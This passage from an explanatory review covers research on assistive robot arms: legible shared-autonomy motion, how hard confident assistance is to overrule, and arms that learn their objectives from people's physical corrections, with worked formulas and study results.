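| 80% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The program therefore influences the arm's movement most when its confidence in its guess is high and the object is near. If the user lets go of the stick, the program takes over completely.

Twenty people tried this in a simulation, using a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the program paused so they could say whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred.

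| | Standard assistance (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials where people said the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials where people identified the inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With standard assistance, people identified the goal correctly only slightly more than half the time. Medium legibility produced nearly all of the improvement seen with the strongest setting. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive and preferred the medium one, although its motion was slightly less clear.

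That reaction fits earlier research. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that people's preference for forceful assistance depended on how accurately the robot predicted their goal and how hard the task seemed. In another study the paper cites, people with spinal cord injuries used a robotic arm for three weeks. Full autonomy took them much less effort, but they were more satisfied on average when they controlled the arm themselves.

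Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible motion, they put 27% less effort into the joystick, but the task took 12% longer, at 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask questions, partly for safety, so the drop in effort is indirect evidence that people understood the arm's guess. They may have recognised a correct guess and let the arm finish, but they would also have pushed less if they had stopped paying attention.

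### When the guess is wrong

Showing a guess should matter most when the guess is wrong, but neither experiment tested what happens when the program is confident and mistaken. In the simulation's legible trials, people almost always identified the robot's goal correctly and said it had understood them, so it must rarely have guessed wrong. The researchers acknowledge that an assertive arm could make a mistake more obvious but also harder for the user to ignore.

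The formula for b shows how hard the program could be to resist. In the simulation, the user's command and the program's had the same top speed. If the program is certain of the wrong object and the dot is close to that object, the user's share of control is only 0.2. Even if she pushes the stick fully away from the object, the dot still moves towards it at 60% of full speed. At that distance, pushing straight back cannot stop the dot once the program's confidence exceeds 70%.

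The program infers her goal from her commands, so her push also counts as evidence. But when two objects stand close together, pushing straight back counts against both almost equally. She would do better to push towards the far side of the object she wants, exaggerating her movement as the arm does. She can't object by releasing the joystick, which stopped the wheelchair in *SWADAPT1* but here lets the program finish the task.

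A program of this kind also can't guess correctly if the user wants something that isn't on its list. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports that an established form of assistance did significantly worse than no assistance in this situation. The arm alternated between the two objects it had been programmed to recognise while the user tried to steer it to a third. One user thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!"

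The closest test of whether people notice a wrong goal sooner when the robot makes it obvious is not encouraging. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each supervised 64 trials in which a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could grab the arm and move it at any time. A competent version was set to succeed in 75% of trials and an incompetent one in 25%. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed the holes altogether.

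People corrected the competent robot with 16% of its path left when its motion was legible and 14% when it was only predictable. With the incompetent robot, they waited until less than 5% was left for either kind of motion. Legibility also had no significant effect on how well they judged whether a correction was necessary. Only ten people saw each combination of competence and motion, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Legible motion is designed to distinguish one hole from another, so it also does little to help people recognize a near miss.

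The robot's competence made a clearer difference. People failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the competent one's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's movements that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent one's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and intervene as soon as something seems wrong. If so, people may push a usually reliable robot aside even when it is resisting for a good reason.

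A better test of legible assistance would make the user's goal differ from the program's guess partway through the task. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) includes a task in which people switch from one item of stationery to another while the arm is moving. It would also help to compare motion with other ways of showing a guess, such as the pictures and sounds that 25 people tried in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026).

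### A push that changes the objective

A person who notices that an arm is doing the wrong thing can push it. An ordinary compliant arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path, so it yields to her push and returns when she lets go. If it is carrying a mug too high above a table, she has to hold it down for the whole movement.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treat the push as evidence that the arm has the wrong objective. Their program works as follows:

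1. It plans the path with the highest total score. Each feature of a path, such as its height above the table, contributes to the score according to a weight, θ.
2. When the person pushes, the program estimates the path she wants by bending the planned one like an elastic band. The pushed point moves, its neighbours follow and the ends stay put.
3. It compares the features of the two paths, Φ, and changes the weights.
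4. It plans a new path with the new weights, and the arm follows that one.

The third step uses this rule:

θ_new = θ_old + α × [Φ(path she seems to want) − Φ(planned path)]

The learning rate, α, determines how much the arm learns from each push.

In an example with invented numbers, the arm chooses between three paths. A path's score is θ times its average height, minus its length, both in centimetres. At first θ is 0, so height doesn't matter and the arm picks the shortest path. The person pushes down, which lowers the path's average height above the table from 40 cm to 30 cm. With α = 0.05, θ becomes 0 + 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5. A second push, which lowers the new path by another 10 cm, makes θ −1.

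| Path | Average height | Length | Score at first (θ = 0) | After one push (θ = −0.5) | After two pushes (θ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 cm | 100 cm | **−100** | −120 | −140 |
| Middle | 25 cm | 104 cm | −104 | **−116.5** | −129 |
| Low | 10 cm | 112 cm | −112 | −117 | **−122** |

The first push moves the arm to the middle path and the second to the low one. If the first push had lowered the path by only 5 cm, θ would have been −0.25 and the high path would still have won by a quarter of a point. The real program chooses from a continuous range of paths, but a similar threshold may explain one participant's remark that the robot sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" when pushed hard enough.

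That participant was one of ten, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected a seven-jointed arm in three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it lower and keeping it away from a laptop. Bajcsy and colleagues showed them the wrong path and the right one beforehand. Participants pushed the learning arm with significantly less force and for less time than a compliant arm that did not learn, and the learning arm kept closer to the desired behaviour. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the robot understood what they wanted at 5.10 for the learning arm and 1.70 for the compliant one. Their ratings of how easy the two arms were to anticipate did not differ significantly.

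The arm in this experiment had the wrong objective and was not refusing anything. The results show that people can change a machine's objective by pushing it. But the participants had been told the right objective, so the results don't show that people would know when to push.

### Why the arm keeps resisting

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that an arm that learns from a push should still resist it. If the program started each new plan from wherever the person had moved the arm's hand, she would feel no force and could not easily tell where the arm was heading or whether it needed another correction.

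With the resistance left in, she can feel the arm push back while its plan differs from what she is doing. When the program finishes a new plan that goes her way, she can feel the arm change course and stop pushing. The wheelchair joystick might have felt much the same when it gave way after 1.5 seconds of disagreement. With an arm, she can let go to find out whether it has changed its objective or merely yielded, because an arm that merely yielded drifts back to its old path.

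### Overruling once or changing the reason

If a user holds a compliant arm down, she overrules it only while she holds it. If her push changes the arm's objective, the arm no longer has a reason to resist, so she does not have to overrule it again. In an intermediate case, the arm keeps to the path she pushed it onto but does not learn why she pushed it.

| How the arm responds to a push | After she lets go | At a second table |
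|---|---|---|
| Yields and returns | Goes back to carrying the cup high | Carries it high |
| Keeps the bent path | Stays lower near the place where she pushed | Carries it high |
| Changes its objective | Plans a lower path for the rest of the task | Carries it low there too |

Losey and colleagues compared the last two responses in a simulation where the arm had to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The arm that changed its objective avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The arm that changed only its path needed more corrections and more effort, because each push corrected only part of the route.

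But the person does not always want a lasting change. If she lifts the arm to clear a tall vase, she is making an exception, and the arm should not learn to carry every cup high. The force on the arm is the same whether she wants an exception or a lasting change. Bajcsy and colleagues left open how and when an arm should apply what it has learned to a new task. A cautious design could apply each correction only to the current task until she has made the same correction on several occasions.

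Words can mark an exception more easily than a push can. For example, an operator promised to catch Briggs and Scheutz's robot if it walked off one edge, which gave it no reason to walk off others.

A push is also much better evidence about what a person wants than about the world. If she presses a cup towards the table, she probably wants it lower. But if she pushes against a machine that has detected a hazard, the hazard may still be there. The machine could treat that push as a reason to recheck its sensors.

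### Accidental lessons

Moving one part of a jointed arm often moves another, so people teach the arm things they did not intend. Losey and colleagues simulated someone who wanted a cup carried lower but also tended to pull it towards her own body. The arm learned to pass closer to her, and she had to make further corrections to undo that. They then had the arm change only the weight of the feature, such as the cup's height, that the push had altered most. This reduced the number of time steps in which the simulated person intervened from an average of 5.24 to 3.56.

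Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm. When the cup was both too high and tilted, changing one weight at a time produced a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, that rule protected the cup's angle, which was already right, but the arm learned the correct height less accurately. People felt they had less to undo with this rule, although they did not use significantly less force or time.

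A different problem arises if the person cares about something the program has no feature for. She may be turning a cup upright while the program can learn only about its height. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, reduce what the arm learns from such a push. Their program compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features it can measure:

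confidence ∝ 1 ÷ (push² − smallest sufficient push²)

If she pushes down with 10 newtons when 9 would have been enough, the difference between the squares of the two forces is 19. If she twists the cup with 10 newtons and happens to lower it as much as a 2-newton push would, the difference is 96. The program's confidence that it can explain her push is about five times lower in the second case, so it changes the weight on height less. In a study with 12 people, this reduced unintended learning when the program lacked the relevant feature and did no significant harm when the feature was present.

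The drawback is that the arm ignores her and returns to its path, and she can't feel whether it has rejected her correction or failed to understand it. She would probably push harder, which would make the arm less likely to learn. If a push twice as hard has twice the effect, both squares are four times as large, and by this formula the program's confidence falls to a quarter.

The program can also be confident in a wrong guess. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm along a whole path while keeping a cup away from their bodies, but the program had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the program inferred with high confidence that the people were protecting the laptop. If somebody later moved the laptop, an arm that had learned this might carry hot coffee past the person it was supposed to avoid.

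Fixed limits can keep a push from teaching the arm some dangerous motions. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the planner had to avoid collisions with the table, the laptop and the person, whatever weights the arm had learned. These limits apply only to where the arm moves by itself, and a person can still push a compliant arm past them. They also don't cover hazards short of a collision, such as a full cup passing a few centimetres from a child's face. If the sensors falsely detect an obstacle, pushing the arm won't remove it from the plan, so the person needs another way to correct the error.

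Newer methods infer less from each correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assume only that the corrected movement was better than the one it replaced, not that it was ideal, because someone who grabs an arm to save a laptop isn't demonstrating the best way to carry a cup. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), people's corrections determine the directions in which a robot may adjust its movements, and a reward for succeeding at the task determines the adjustment itself. The robot then depends less on how precise any one push is, but it may not end up doing what the person showed it.

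### What the arm learns from waiting, and what the person can feel

The timing of a correction can also help a robot infer the person's goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used recordings of 3,585 corrections by 120 people to test whether a program could infer a person's goal as soon as they took hold of the arm. Adding the timing to the position and direction of the first movement made the inference more accurate, except when the researchers included the very latest corrections. An arm could therefore start to give way before the person had finished pushing. But many people waited until the task was almost over, when little was left to change.

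Wang and Fitzgerald also use what the arm did before a correction. They assume that, in the person's judgement, the arm's behaviour either got worse until she stepped in or improved first and then got worse. In tests on 876 corrections, combining this information with the correction itself worked well for inferring people's goals and predicting when they would intervene, even for people whose data was not used in training.

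Treating the absence of a push as approval is riskier. The people supervising the incompetent robot let about one in nine of its mistakes pass, and a user with weak arms may let many more pass because she can't reach or move the robot's arm.

The person also needs to find out what the arm has learned before it acts on a wrong lesson. The arm can signal this where she is already holding it. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) describes a soft sleeve around the arm that inflates more firmly at the parts of a task where the robot is less certain. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues found that people who could feel such signals taught the robot faster and gave better demonstrations than people who had only a visual display.

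The sleeve's firmness shows how certain the robot is, but not what it is certain about. If a user steered a cup away from her body and the arm mistakenly learned to avoid the laptop, the sleeve would soften just as it would if the arm had learned to keep the cup away from her.
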